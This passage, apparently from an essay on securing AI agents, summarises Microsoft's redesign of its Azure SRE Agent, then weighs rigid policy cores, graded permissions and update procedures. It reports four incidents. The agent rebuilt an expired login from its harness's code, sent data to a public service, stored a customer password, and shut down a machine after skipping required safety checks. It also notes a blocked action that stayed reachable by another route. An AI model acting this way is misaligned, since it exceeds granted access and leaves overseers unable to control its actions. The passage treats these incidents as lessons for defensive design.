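Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, much like the web shop's agent. Its engineers didn't want a person to have to approve every step, but they also didn't want the agent to hold standing credentials, which are keys that remain valid from one task to the next. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes what they changed after a year in production.

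Four incidents prompted the redesign, none of them involving an attacker:

- When its access to GitHub expired during a test, the agent read its harness's source code and rebuilt the login process. It got a researcher to complete the login and stored the new keys.
- The agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
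- It had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case that had been safe.

Microsoft moved agent-written code into a small virtual machine, separate from the harness. Programs there receive a stand-in for each key. A proxy outside the machine exchanges the stand-in for the real key, but only for one request to one destination for one approved operation. The agent can use a service without being able to steal access to it, so approvals are no longer needed to protect the keys.

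An agent with a valid key can still take a bad action, so Microsoft also limits what the agent can do. It can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete. Microsoft acknowledges that this treats restarting a test server the same as restarting a critical one. Microsoft is building a separate check that would score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk actions proceed without approval. In the fourth incident, such a check should have detected that two of the five safety checks were missing.

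This is a sensible compromise, but the article gives no figures for false refusals, waiting times or later incidents, so it doesn't show how much work the agent saves. It also reports gaps, such as an action that the system blocked through one tool but that was still possible through another route until Microsoft closed that route.

Customers may not get the strictest settings either. The August article describes a sandbox that blocks outside connections by default, while a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's network documentation lists unrestricted access as the default. The article also says that real credentials never enter the sandbox, while Microsoft's security documentation describes a separate service that gives each tool a short-lived token, some lasting about an hour. The product may have changed between versions, but the difference in defaults illustrates a common temptation to choose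 convenient settings and leave customers to tighten them.

### A rigid core and its mistakes

Any mechanism for updating a core can also be used to attack it, and a tired engineer could be persuaded to use it to weaken the core. Making the core slow to change removes much of this danger, but it also means that mistakes in the core take longer to fix.

Suppose a rule wrongly blocks a restart five times a day, and an engineer spends 20 minutes each time doing the job by hand. If the company corrects the rule in a day, the manual work takes less than two hours. If the correction takes two weeks, the work adds up to about 23 hours. The company may also lose sales while customers wait.

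The company can quickly stop the agent if a rule allows too much, but it has no equally safe quick fix for a rule that forbids too much. An attacker would want rules to be relaxed in a hurry, so the company has to accept some lost work.

How rigid a rule should be also depends on how often the facts behind it change. The rule that the agent should never see the provider's keys is unlikely to change next month, but the list of servers and the daily spending limit probably will. The company can keep the list and the limit in a signed settings file that the core can read but the agent can't edit, so that opening a second shop doesn't require new code. Software outside the core can stay freely editable. In Exo, this cut the cost of a new AppWorld task by 61%.

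Every change also takes extra engineering work. seL4's complete proof took years, but automatic tools can check narrower properties quickly. CORDE's checker examined whether 184 lines of agent code could leak private data by writing it to the wrong place. Including the libraries the code used, it analyzed 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes. Engineers could run this check after every change, but people would still have to review the components it relies on but does not verify, such as the program that runs the model.

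Confidential computing can make this maintenance harder. Nvidia's profiling tool disables its tracing of the graphics processor in confidential mode because the traces could leak protected data, so engineers have less information for finding out why a model runs 35% slower.

### Three ways to lower the cost

A company can make the core smaller, match its permissions to the consequences of each action, or adopt an update procedure that is slow but open to proposals from anyone.

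| Response | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller core | Engineering effort, and refusals from unnecessary rules | The guarantee covers fewer harms |
| Graded permissions | Delay, and approvals for minor actions | The core may misjudge an action's consequences |
| Slow, open updates | Harm from hasty or secret changes | Mistaken refusals last longer |

The best first step is to remove rules from the core that the guarantee doesn't need, because they can only make the system slower, less flexible or less useful. Once the company has removed them, shrinking the core further means guaranteeing less. It also does little to reduce the delay, which comes mostly from the barrier.

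Graded permissions improve everyday usefulness the most. NVIDIA recommends four levels for coding agents. The strictest blocks access to critical files outside the workspace, even if the user approves. The second lets the agent read and write freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files. The third allows specific operations that the work requires, and the fourth requires case-by-case approval for everything else. Anthropic's auto mode similarly lets Claude read and search without a check and edit files within the project, where users can review and reverse the changes.

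Suppose the cloud agent takes 200 actions a day: 150 only read data, 45 make changes that are easy to undo, and five make irreversible changes. If the core requires approval for every change, the engineer receives 50 requests. After roughly that many, Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. If the core requires approval only for the five irreversible changes, the engineer has time to check the target and the backups before answering. Reducing the number of requests won't be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. Each request should also include the consequence, such as "this permanently deletes last month's orders", not just the command.

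Grading actions by risk adds a new way to fail, because an action the core puts in too lenient a category skips the check it needed. Categories are safest when they depend on facts the core can look up, such as whether a server is on the production list. A language model's estimate of the risk should be used only to move actions to stricter categories.

An open update procedure deals with the mistakes that remain. People who run into a false refusal often didn't write the rules, so anyone should be able to report one, see the proposed correction and read the test results. For urgent cases, two engineers could sign an exception that allows one named action and expires within an hour. The rule stays in force for everything else, and the log records how often people had to override it. If the engineers sign the same exception every week, they should correct the rule before signing becomes a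 habit.
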